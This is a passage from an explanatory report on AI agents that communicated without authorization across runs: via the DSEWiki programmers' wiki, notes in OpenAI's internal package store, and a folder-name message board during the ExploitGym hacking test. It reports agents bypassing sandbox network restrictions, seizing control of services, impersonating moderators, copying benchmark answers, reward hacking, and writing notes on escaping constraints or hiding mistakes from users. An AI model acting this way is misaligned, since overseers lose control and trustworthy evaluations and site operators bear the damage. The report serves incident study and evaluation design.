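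According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic found that blocking a list of addresses was not enough. Every new query can create a new address that isn't on the list. Blocking whole shops would remove more of the pages, but evaluators would first have to know which shops create them, and some questions might depend on information from those sites.

The post's author suggests entering a benchmark's questions into the search features of such websites before the benchmark's release, then checking regularly for new pages. Entering the questions could backfire, since each search might create the kind of page the evaluator wants to avoid. Looking for existing pages through a general search engine would be safer.

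The author also proposes running agents' searches in an environment that cannot write to the public web. BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp, comes close to this by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, the agents' search and reading tools on BrowseComp-Plus used only this collection. No query has to reach a shop, so a run leaves no new pages, and an agent cannot find pages that earlier runs created after the collection was fixed. But such a test no longer measures how well an agent copes with the changing and unreliable material on the live web.

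## Public wikis: answers posted during timed web-research tasks

In May and June 2026, AI agents deliberately wrote to each other on DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers. The agents whose BrowseComp queries became shop pages, by contrast, probably had no reader in mind. The agents on DSEWiki posted answers to the questions they had been set, asked for answers they lacked and shared ways around the restrictions on their work. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 of their posts. Many of the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers call the wiki a message board, meaning an improvised place where agents leave messages for one another without permission.

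DSEWiki is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade. It keeps old versions of its pages, which let the researchers reconstruct most of what a moderator had deleted.

The published counts differ because they cover different material. The total of 18,000 posts includes all the sites in the original report, and about 17,000 of those posts were on DSEWiki. The dataset the researchers released is smaller, with 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages under 3,103 names, according to TechSpot. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the full number of names as more than 3,700. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents there were, since one agent may have used several names and several agents may have shared a name. For comparison, people had created 2,640 pages on DSEWiki since 2001, according to Cornelißen's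 *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026).

### Five questions and very little time

Von Arx and colleagues inferred the task from the agents' posts. Each run had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking up figures on statistics websites, such as wages from US census data or education indicators from the OECD.

The agent had plenty of time for the first question, 15 minutes and 44 seconds in one example. During the break that followed, which could last more than 40 minutes, it could search the web and run experiments, but it did not know the next question. From the second question onwards, it had to answer very quickly. One limit was 65 seconds, and Cornelißen found others as short as 13 seconds. An agent can easily need longer than that to open a website, choose the right table and read off a value.

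Cornelißen reports that later groups of runs got the same questions as earlier ones, so an agent could immediately submit an answer that an earlier run had posted. If the post contained only the order of the questions, the agent could look up the next figure during the break. Some agents also tried to work out the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates a seemingly random sequence, to predict questions nobody had posted yet.

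The researchers do not know whether the runs were part of a test or of training. In training, a copied answer could also have earned a reward.

### One figure for Nevada

The page title DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5 is typical of how the agents labeled their material. Data USA is a website that presents US public statistics, and the rest of the title suggests a series of questions about cashiers with master's degrees. An agent could tell from the title alone whether the page covered its task. The page also recorded how long agents believed they had for each question.

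Cornelißen quotes two examples of agents posting answers. On June 16, an agent called GrocerySequenceAgentApr27 reported on the third question in a series that covered Georgia, then Arkansas, then Nevada. The Nevada question had a 17-second limit, and the post gave the answer as 20,369. The agent's name suggests that the figure related to grocery stores, but a reader with the same question would not need that explained.

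An agent called AgentProbeAssistantX2027 wrote the second post. It reported that its own group of runs had also been given the Nevada question, this time with a 30-second limit, and that it had "answered 20,369 instantly". Cornelißen places this post 20 minutes after the first, but the times mentioned in the two posts are more than nine hours apart, so the agents may have been reading different clocks.

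A run that found the first post before its series began could prepare for all three states. A run that found it just before the Nevada question could still use the number, but a run that had already passed that question gained nothing. Differences in time limits did not matter because the answer was the same.

Both agents wrote "CONFIRMED", but the second post is a weak check on the number. It does show that the question came up again. The second agent answered instantly, so it cannot have looked up the figure after the question arrived. It might have learned from the wiki that Nevada was coming and looked up the figure during the break, in which case its agreement would be independent evidence. If it copied the number, its agreement is no evidence. Neither agent said in its post whether the scorer accepted the answer.

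Agents could check methods more reliably than answers, because it is usually obvious when a method fails. One question asked for an OECD education figure to two decimal places, but the downloadable spreadsheet was less precise. On June 20, an agent posted a method for getting the figure by bypassing the sandbox's network restrictions. Fourteen minutes later, another agent reported that the method had worked.

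These posts are better evidence that agents use earlier runs' artifacts than the BrowseComp case, where an agent recognized earlier queries but apparently dismissed them. But the posts show only what an agent chose to write down. The researchers have neither the agents' chains of thought nor their scores, so they cannot tell how many runs read an answer and submitted it without posting anything, or how much this raised their scores.

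### From May 11 to July 2

The agents were supposed to have only read access to the internet, but they found a way to use it to write. Their first known attempt was on a public test wiki on May 11, and their first successful post on DSEWiki was on May 24. At that stage they mostly posted lists of links useful for their tasks, which they may have saved for themselves as much as for others.

A moderator noticed the links on June 2 and removed them as spam, according to Willison's timeline. The cleanup interrupted the agents for four days at most, since they made edits on 26 of the 30 days before they stopped.

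Activity rose sharply on June 16. The agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, at least 70 percent of all the posts in the report. They also began addressing one another directly and pooling their results. The posts do not show why this happened then. OpenAI may have started a much larger batch of runs, or the short time limits may have been new.

The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening. Cornelißen reports that at the peak, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. Agents replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and each time somebody restored it.

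On June 19, an agent noticed that the moderator was removing pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup copy with a name beginning "ZZZ", so that it would be among the last removed, and left a notice telling readers where to look if the original disappeared. Whatever the early lists of links were for, this notice was a message to other agents, since an agent that only wanted to keep its own notes would hardly need one.

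In other posts, some agents impersonated the wiki's moderators. Others set up what the researchers call heartbeat pages, which agents could use to work out when their sessions were about to end.

The posts stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a last flurry on a different topic on July 1 and 2. Editing DSEWiki has required a password since September 4, the day the report came out. Helmut Leitner, the retired software developer in Austria who hosts the wiki, gave the agents' activity as the reason.

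### More sites in September

The original report also included smaller numbers of posts on other sites, including Uncyclopedia, a parody of Wikipedia. Within days, other people used the names and phrases from DSEWiki to find more. In a September 9 Reuters report, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals and groups. Everyone they spoke to had found more than 10 new sites, with one researcher counting 18 and Von Arx's group counting 23. Reuters could not verify every site.

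Most of the investigators identified the same core set of wikis, websites for storing text, and link shorteners at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. The other sites were mostly obscure and included the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, wikis about games, and a hobbyist site about text-editing software.

Some of these sites served the same purpose as DSEWiki. A Massachusetts high school teacher had set up a chemistry wiki in 2008, and agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help each other. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) also describes more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

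In another case, agents requested the address of one Vanderbilt campus news page tens of thousands of times, perhaps without meaning to write to anyone. The requests contained queries for FBI crime data. The university's public statistics page logged these queries, along with someone else's access key that the agents had been using for them. A later agent could have learned from the log what earlier agents were looking for, as it could from the shops' query pages, but Nolan does not report that any did.

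The evidence connecting these sites with the DSEWiki agents varies in strength. Some investigators found identical text posted on DSEWiki and another site at around the same time, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Others relied on similar usernames or on questions about the same obscure statistics. Axios reported that most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and that nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to a particular company.

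In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its own investigation. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia pages. Agents that OpenAI probably operated had also taken notes about their tasks in Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, but this "did not appear to turn into coordination". The notes seem not to have started an exchange like the one on DSEWiki, perhaps because too few agents with the same questions found them.

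### Evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half the accounts on DSEWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names alone are weak evidence of who created the accounts, because anyone can choose any name on an open wiki.

The network addresses are better evidence. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's service for fetching web pages.

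The timing of visits from OpenAI points more directly to the company. On June 21, addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first appeared, and the visitors browsed the site as people do. The agents stopped posting the next day. Thirty-three OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki on June 26. That day accounts for 30 percent of the activity the researchers attribute to people at the company.

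Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI discovered the message board and probably intervened. Many people at OpenAI took an interest in the dormant German wiki the week the runs ended. The runs might have been due to end on June 22 anyway, but that would not explain this interest. If OpenAI did intervene, it apparently did not stop every agent at once, because there were posts on July 1 and 2.

On September 5, OpenAI described the incident as one in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". The statement confirms the researchers' conclusion about DSEWiki, but because OpenAI did not name the sites, it does not establish which of the sites that investigators found later were part of the same incident.

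### How the agents found the same wiki

An agent can read another's posts only if both visit the same site, and the web has a vast number of sites. Several explanations are possible for why so many agents ended up on DSEWiki, and more than one may be true.

The agents may have chosen the wiki independently, since copies of one model that face the same obstacle are likely to think of similar solutions. An old wiki that accepted edits from agents with read-only access may have been a focal point, an option that separate parties tend to pick without communicating because it stands out to each of them.

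While looking for traces of AI agents online, Von Arx and colleagues asked Kimi K3, a model from a company other than OpenAI, which kinds of software might accept edits of this sort. Its suggestions included early wikis. When the researchers asked for specific examples, it listed DSEWiki's family of wiki software second among the wikis. OpenAI's agents could therefore plausibly have thought of this software without help. Willison thinks that they knew of the weakness and actively searched for wikis that had it. The attempt on a test wiki almost two weeks before the first DSEWiki post is consistent with such a search.

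However, this explains the choice of software better than the choice of website. The agents tried several wikis running on similar software, but DSEWiki received about 17,000 of the 18,000 posts in the original report. If the agents had chosen independently, their posts would probably have been more evenly spread, unless DSEWiki came up first whenever an agent searched for a suitable wiki.

Earlier posts could have attracted later agents. Page titles such as DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5 contained the words another agent would use to search for the same figure. If a search engine had indexed these pages, an agent could have come across them while doing its task honestly. Links that agents left on other sites could also have led agents to them. Once an agent reached DSEWiki, it would often have found the front page full of links. Each new post would have given the next agent more to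 find, which could turn a small initial advantage into a large one, but this does not explain how the first agents got there.

Willison suggests, as a third possibility, that reinforcement learning taught the model where to look. If the model was rewarded during training for copying answers from DSEWiki, the updates could have made opening that wiki a habit. A later agent might then go there at the start of a run without having seen a link to it, although it would still have to get each answer from the wiki.

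Willison offers this explanation as a guess and has asked OpenAI to confirm it. It can be true only if the runs were part of training, which the researchers could not establish. It also cannot explain the first visit, because training can reward a visit only after some run has made one. The surge of June 16 came more than three weeks after the first DSEWiki post, so an updated model might have caused it, but a larger batch of runs would look the same from outside.

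OpenAI could use its own records to test whether training taught the model DSEWiki's address. If it did, agents from late in training should have opened the wiki directly, while earlier ones should have reached it through a search or a link. A model from the end of training should also suggest the wiki more often than one from the beginning when both are run in a fresh sandbox without search results.

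The address might also have come through an internal package store, where agents at OpenAI were leaving notes during the same months. Von Arx and colleagues think those agents were probably a separate group, and no published evidence shows that the address passed between the two groups.

The simplest explanation for the current evidence is that some agents found DSEWiki by looking for a site they could write to, and their posts helped others find it. Training may have strengthened the habit, but the posts can be explained without assuming that it did.

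### OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI did not publicly describe the wiki incident until Reuters and the researchers had reported it on September 4. In a statement posted the next day, the company said it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways and had already published examples. It considered the wiki incident "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". Misalignment here means a model does not behave as its developers intend. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement in full.

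The statement compared this with the July breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI treated that breach as a security incident and disclosed it the day after it began working with Hugging Face. It had traditionally treated misalignment as a research matter and reported it in research publications. OpenAI acknowledged that this was no longer enough and promised a framework for reporting such incidents within weeks.

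OpenAI's distinction has some basis. Satter and Seetharaman also judge that posting on the wikis fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. But the distinction depends on how much damage an incident does, and outsiders could learn something important about how agents behave from the wiki incident, however little damage it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that the agents had been given ordinary web searches. The agents in the Hugging Face case were taking a hacking test, so their behavior might have seemed peculiar to that kind of task. Mowshowitz concedes that the wiki posts showed no capabilities that later events didn't also show.

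OpenAI has not said when it learned of the posts. The visits to DSEWiki suggest that some of its staff knew by June 21, more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but do not show how far the information spread within the company. Anonymous sources told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Willison doubted that a cover-up would have made sense, since the evidence was on public websites all along.

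According to Nolan, OpenAI limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach to roughly the week of the breach. Neither of the final reports published on August 26 explicitly mentions the wiki.

OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, which confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline, if the incident was serious enough for one to apply. No US law required the company to disclose the incident.

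Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. The operator of DSEWiki had spent hours cleaning up after the agents. Leitner held "the people and organizations behind" the agents responsible, rather than the agents themselves.

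## Notes in a shared package store during OpenAI training runs

While some OpenAI agents were posting on DSEWiki, others were leaving notes for each other inside the company, through a service that supplied software to their sandboxes. They began doing this during training, when anything that helped them complete a task could earn a reward. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues investigated that breach independently, but their investigation did not cover the earlier training runs, so the account of May and June relies on OpenAI's description of its own records.

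### Why many sandboxes used one store

An agent that writes code often needs packages, which are ready-made software such as a library for reading spreadsheets. Programmers usually download them from public registries. OpenAI instead ran its own installation of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and can fetch new ones from outside, and its sandboxes got their packages there. This reduced the agents' direct contact with the internet and made installation more reliable.

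Some runs could also read web pages through a separate service called WebCache, which applied central restrictions. Other runs had no internet access, depending on the task.

Each run had its own container, but many runs shared one Artifactory installation and login. Wijk and colleagues point out that Artifactory does not isolate its users from each other, so an agent could see signs of what other agents were installing before any of them had written a message. The login also let agents write files. OpenAI had set up the store to keep sandboxes off the internet, but it also gave agents a shared place to read and write, like the download folder in the lighthouse example.

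Notes also last well in a package store, because it is designed to keep files until someone needs them. A note left there in mid-May could remain until OpenAI replaced the store in early July, far longer than the run that produced it.

### From a stray file to a message board

On May 8, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on several Google Drive files, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material on its behalf, a technique called server-side request forgery. The attempt failed, but while trying, the agent wrote a file to the store. OpenAI calls the file incidental, which would make it a trace rather than a message.

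OpenAI's staff had described the events earlier, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported from the talk that the agent was stuck on a cybersecurity evaluation and left a note telling other agents about its discovery. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the same talk but reports only that one agent discovered it could leave files and that another later used the store to ask a question. The technical report, which is more detailed, agrees with Nextgov's account rather than Axios', so the file was probably a by-product and not a deliberate note.

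A table in OpenAI's report lists an earlier file that an agent wrote to the same store on April 20, but the report does not explain what the file contained or why the agent wrote it.

On May 12, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not get. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file and could be reached through a note in Artifactory. Unlike the file from May 8, this note was clearly a message. It named the database file and asked other agents to "upload if found!"

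OpenAI does not report that the agent had seen the earlier file. In the company's description, the agent's reasoning started from the possibility that other agents existed, not from anything they had left behind. The two agents may therefore have discovered independently that they could write to the store.

The next day, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same protein file. This experiment had web access through WebCache, and the agent searched for the file in several ways, including by name and by digest, a short code computed from a file's contents. When these searches failed, it tried to find the file on Hugging Face, where it thought the exercise might have originated, using a login token that was already exposed online. OpenAI does not say whether this agent read the note or whether anyone ever uploaded the file, so the first request on the message board may have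 gone unanswered.

Also on May 13, other agents exploring Artifactory began to find notes that asked for information or resources. Agents added their own requests, and over time the notes became what OpenAI calls a message board. Agents could use it with the login they already had for installing packages. According to Nextgov, some agents began assigning work to each other or left scripts so that another model could continue where they had stopped.

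In the store, agents with different tasks shared requests and methods. These notes differed from most of the posts on DSEWiki, where many agents had the same questions and could copy each other's answers. A script for getting past a network restriction can help with almost any task, unlike a figure for Nevada, which helps with only one question. OpenAI's account of May and June includes no case of an agent copying another's answer from the store, so it can't be used to estimate how much the notes changed any score.

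It is also unclear when agents began replying to each other's notes. OpenAI's table dates the first confirmed two-way message to June 17, on a second installation of Artifactory. That may be only the first such message on that installation, and agents might have replied to each other on the original one earlier.

The evidence that agents used what they read is better. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and OpenAI found that they had relied partly on information from the message board. The table dates the first evidence of agents explicitly sharing the syntax for this technique to June 26, so the May notes may have contained less specific help. During these weeks, agents also exploited flaws in Artifactory to gain control of the service.

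Nextgov reports that the agents were in separate experiments, and OpenAI's report describes them as working on independent tasks. They had no assignment to work together. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, instead describes them as copies the model had made of itself to tackle an impossible task. If that were correct, the notes would look more like ordinary teamwork within one run.

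### How training could reinforce the habit

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the events from a video of the Black Hat talk. In a later comment, Willison noted that OpenAI's speakers had mentioned a training run and a "reward signal", and suspected that this was key to understanding what went wrong. When a trick earns a reward in training, the model can learn to repeat it, which does not happen in a test because testing does not change the model.

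OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. With the company's collaboration tool, a model can start a few helper agents, divide a task among them and exchange information with them. After the July breach, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from past training runs and found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate even though the tool was not enabled. These cases involved several models, including the internal research model responsible for most of the breach.

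At first, agents often wrote notes to a shared service to store information for themselves, as external memory, or to test how the service worked. When another agent found one of these notes, it sometimes inferred that other agents were present and that they could use the service to collaborate. OpenAI concludes that training then reinforced this behavior, and that this probably made it easier for agents to think of using Artifactory as a message board.

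An agent can learn from a note that other agents exist, even if the note contains nothing useful to it. An agent on BrowseComp learned this from the shop pages, but an agent that finds a note in a shared store can also easily reply in the same place.

OpenAI illustrates the kind of message it found with a hypothetical example. An agent puts the text "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?" into a web address stored on a shared index page, offering one answer and asking for another. This resembles the exchanges on DSEWiki more than the request for a protein file, although OpenAI does not connect the example with the wiki.

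Reward could encourage agents to read notes, because an agent that finds a working method in one may complete a task it would otherwise have failed, and training then makes it more likely to look for notes again. Writing a helpful note is harder to explain, because the benefit goes to another run. OpenAI believes the behavior carried over from training with the collaboration tool, where agents do benefit from working with each other.

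Training could encourage agents to write notes in other ways. An algorithm that rewards a run as a whole can reinforce actions that contributed nothing to the result, including a note the agent happened to leave. A forum post, *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, raises the possibility that developers also reward every agent in a shared workspace for the group's total score, which could teach agents to help others with unrelated tasks. OpenAI has not reported training its models this way.

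OpenAI gives two detailed examples of agents being rewarded for related behavior, but neither involves a note. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing the library's behavior, without seeing the original program. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

In the other example, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" date and hour on a locally hosted social media site. The site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to gain control of the machine and changed the time, and it also received a reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a general pattern of agents learning to exploit their environment when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken.

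The tasks behind the first notes in Artifactory do not completely fit this pattern. An agent that cannot get a file it needs presumably gets no reward for asking for it, unless another agent supplies the file before the run ends. If training reinforced the habit of leaving notes, the rewards must have come mainly from other runs, where notes either helped or happened to accompany a success. OpenAI reports that such reinforcement took place but does not describe a run in which it did.

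### More serious messages, but not more of them

OpenAI also measured how often agents communicated without authorization during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal research model. The overall rate stayed relatively constant, but more significant communication, such as sharing unintended data with other agents, became much more common as training went on.

Both findings can be true if serious cases were only a small part of the total. Suppose 100 of every million runs included unauthorized communication, both early and late in training, and the serious cases among them rose from 2 to 20. Serious cases would have become ten times as common without changing the overall rate. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's chart uses an expanded scale for the serious cases, which suggests that they were much rarer than the rest.

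The results fit better with training that favored the most useful messages than with training that simply taught agents to communicate more, which should have raised the overall rate. A note asking whether anyone is there rarely helps an agent pass its task, while a working method or a missing file might. But the model was also becoming more capable, so its agents may have had more valuable information to share, which could have made their messages more serious even if training never rewarded them for sharing.

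Other unwanted behavior did become more frequent. In one of the training runs behind the same model, agents increasingly probed parts of the computer system outside their task. Cheating also rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident, mostly because agents found answers on public websites or in the version history of code. An agent that searches more widely for shortcuts is more likely to find another agent's notes, so the increase in probing could have helped the message board grow.

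OpenAI searched for this behavior by examining chains of thought, so it may have missed agents that used a note without mentioning it. The result on communication comes from a single training run, and OpenAI does not compare it with a similar run in which agents had no shared store, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the notes in Artifactory. OpenAI has also not explained exactly how it distinguished serious from less serious communication.

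### What the new store removed

Heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. The next day, OpenAI took the compromised installation offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt installation went online early on July 6. OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared login, blocked the flaws it had found and restricted the requests agents could make. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

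After the replacement, new runs could no longer find the requests, scripts and login details that earlier runs had left in the store. OpenAI's investigators could still study them in the preserved storage.

The notes on the board could pass between models as well as between runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* reports that current and future GPT versions could reach the methods stored there during training or evaluation. A new model could therefore have learned from agents whose training had ended. Deleting the board stopped this, at least through the original store.

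Deleting the files did not change what the models had already learned, because training had updated the internal research model's weights while its agents could use the message board. The leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the board's significance at the time, so they had little reason to suspect that the model might also need attention.

On July 8, agents running the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, built another board in the new store by a different method. This would fit with training having taught the model to look for such channels, but it does not prove it, because the agents again had a shared store and, in many cases, tasks they could not solve. On May 12, an agent in similar circumstances had thought of leaving a note, with no known example to follow.

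A direct test would be to give the same tasks and rebuilt store to two versions of the model, one from before its agents had access to the message board and one from after. If the later version started or joined message boards much more often, training would be a likely cause, though general improvements in ability could explain part of the difference. OpenAI has not reported such a test.

On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the internal research model and the models derived from it, and began moving the saved versions to restricted storage. This keeps the model's habits out of further use, which replacing the store could not do. However, OpenAI had also found improvised communication while training other models. It plans to train future models more on interactions between agents, so that they can better resist harmful messages from unverified sources.

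### Notes for "future versions of itself"

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported in July that an agent had written notes "apparently for future versions of itself", citing three unnamed sources. OpenAI had not yet publicly described the notes in Artifactory. According to the sources, the notes were stored within OpenAI's infrastructure and explained how agents could escape the company's internal restrictions. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected with the breach of Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them.

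The notes in Artifactory fit much of Reuters' description. Agents left them in OpenAI's infrastructure, and some contained methods for getting around network restrictions. In August, OpenAI confirmed that the notes existed. But its technical report does not identify them as the notes Reuters described or mention an agent that addressed future versions of itself. The request on May 12 was meant for any agent that might have the missing file.

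"Future versions" could also mean several things. The forum post on the Reuters report points out that an agent might write notes to read later in the same run, after it has lost part of its context, or for helper agents working on the same task. Either would be normal, apart from the content of these particular notes. It would be more worrying if the agent had deliberately written them to help agents on unrelated tasks escape their restrictions. The phrase could even refer to a later model that OpenAI had not yet trained.

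According to the post, the agent was more likely in the habit of taking notes than planning to help others. OpenAI's later account supports this explanation for the origin of many such notes, since agents often wrote them as external memory. But a note-taking habit does not explain the notes that asked other agents for help. OpenAI has not published the agent's chain of thought, which would probably show which kind of note Reuters' sources had seen.

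In September, OpenAI disclosed another case that sounds similar, one of six incidents it published under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to conceal mistakes and misaligned behavior from the user, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in *OpenAI Caught Its Models Leaving Notes to Successors* (lamplighter, 2026). OpenAI said it had addressed this specific behavior.

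The two cases may be unrelated. The notes in the Reuters report explained how to escape OpenAI's constraints, while GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions were about hiding mistakes from users. OpenAI has confirmed that one of its models wrote instructions for future versions of itself, but not that the model wrote the notes Reuters described.

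## The July 2026 ExploitGym evaluation: agents with the same task find each other's work

On July 8, 2026, two days after OpenAI replaced its package store, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym started a new message board in the replacement store. Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 transcripts from these runs, including the chains of thought, so they could often see what an agent did with a message it found. In the clearest case, an agent asked another run of its own task for its notes, received them, and skipped a check that the notes described as done.

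### What an ExploitGym task requires

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 898 tasks based on real security flaws. The flaws are in ordinary programs (520 tasks), the part of Google's Chromium browser that runs JavaScript (185) and the core of the Linux operating system (193). The agent gets the software, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn the flaw into an attack that runs code the agent should not be able to run. It proves success by submitting a flag, a secret string stored where only such an attack should reach it.

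In the published version of the test, an agent succeeds only if it captures the correct flag by using the flaw it was given. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the transcript and decides whether the first one used that flaw. Agents often get in another way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes, because in the other 90 cases it had used a different route, typically an easier flaw nearby. The judges seem reliable on this point. On 58 runs that people had also assessed, one judge agreed with them every time and another agreed 56 times.

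*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes the designers' own prompt, which tells agents that the final attack "must rely on the given vulnerability". OpenAI's prompt may have been different, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company has not published it. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, OpenAI's instructions also limited agents to the given vulnerability and said they would fail if they used another approach.

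### Tasks that no model had solved

Some of the tasks are probably impossible. For example, a flaw may let an attacker crash a program but not run code in it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they do not have a working attack for every task, so they cannot say which ones are impossible.

The designers estimate that 60 to 70 percent of the tasks are solvable with standard defenses switched off, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. That leaves roughly 270 to 360 impossible tasks. In OpenAI's internal tests, however, there were only 198 tasks, or 22 percent, for which no model had ever produced a correct answer. This is surprising, because the unsolved tasks should include all the impossible ones and some that are just very hard. The designers may have been too pessimistic. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI ran the test without a judge, so an agent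 that reached the flag through a different flaw would have counted as solving the task.

OpenAI began launching the runs on July 7 and added more on July 10 and 11. It launched at least tens of thousands in total, many in parallel, and some had budgets that let them work for days. OpenAI meant the runs to be isolated from one another, but it ran some tasks more than once, and all the runs could reach the same package store.

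The test also gave stuck agents a reason to explore the package store. Because the tasks concern existing software, a stuck agent may try downloading another version of the program or looking for a published attack. In OpenAI's sandboxes, the store was the obvious place to try.

### A message board made of folder names

One of the stuck agents later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It concluded that the task was impossible, because the program discarded the data that the flaw affected. It had already discovered that it could create folders in the store, and it reasoned that "other agents may solve same or related tasks" and could read a message in a folder's name. Late on July 8, it created a folder and used the name to identify the task, describe the problem and ask for ideas.

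The folder's name began with "zz". The tool agents used to list the store's contents sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so folders with this prefix appeared first. Other agents adopted the same prefix.

After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Wijk and colleagues were surprised at how readily agents understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. PHASEONE10841's request for help, for example, was only seven words and abbreviations long. They suggest that the agents could fill in the missing context because they were instances of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. If so, this similarity helped agents understand each other's artifacts as well as find them.

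Other agents had already started a board in a different part of the new store about five hours earlier, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. Two groups of agents had therefore independently found ways to communicate on the same day.

When replies appeared, PHASEONE10841 also wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. They had found its message and copied the method. An agent that sees only the messages cannot easily tell copying from independent invention.

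### The handover

On the morning of July 9, about ten hours after the board began, another run of PHASEONE10841's task found the board. The name this agent gave itself also began with PHASEONE, but OpenAI redacted the rest from the published report. It introduced itself as an exact duplicate with a much larger budget left, asked for PHASEONE10841's full notes and current status, and promised to give credit and collaborate. Its request mentioned a method for working out the flag, so it had evidently already read other messages.

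PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer "can take over research" and chose to share its notes. It put its findings and unfinished projects into a file and posted the file in pieces, because a folder name can hold only a little text. It also explained that agents on the board knew how to work out the flag but had not used it, because they expected a strict scorer to reject it.

The new agent responded positively to the file. It reasoned that it didn't need to inspect the source code of the controller, a part of the test software, because its predecessor had already done so. It also learned that other agents were investigating an outside computer system, and it decided to thank PHASEONE10841 and coordinate with it. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase this reasoning because OpenAI limited how many passages they could quote, so the word "predecessor" may be theirs rather than the agent's.

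The evidence that the agent used an earlier run's work is better here than in the BrowseComp and DSEWiki cases, because the agent states in its reasoning which work it will skip and gives the earlier run's report as the reason.

However, the notes are known to have saved the newcomer only one check, though they probably saved it others that the published excerpt does not mention. If PHASEONE10841 was right that the task could not be solved in the intended way, the notes could not have helped the newcomer do so.

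The newcomer also inherited any mistakes in the notes. If PHASEONE10841 had overlooked something in the controller's source code, the newcomer was less likely to find it. The explanation of the scorer was wrong for OpenAI's version of the test. The newcomer might have made the same mistake without help, since the published paper describes a strict scorer, but the handover gave it a second reason to believe the explanation.

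The two runs overlapped, although "predecessor" also suggests that one ended before the other began. PHASEONE10841 was still running later that day, when it found other agents' posted results and tested them itself. It was both a writer and a reader, unlike the finished runs whose folders Claude Code found in ResearchGym.

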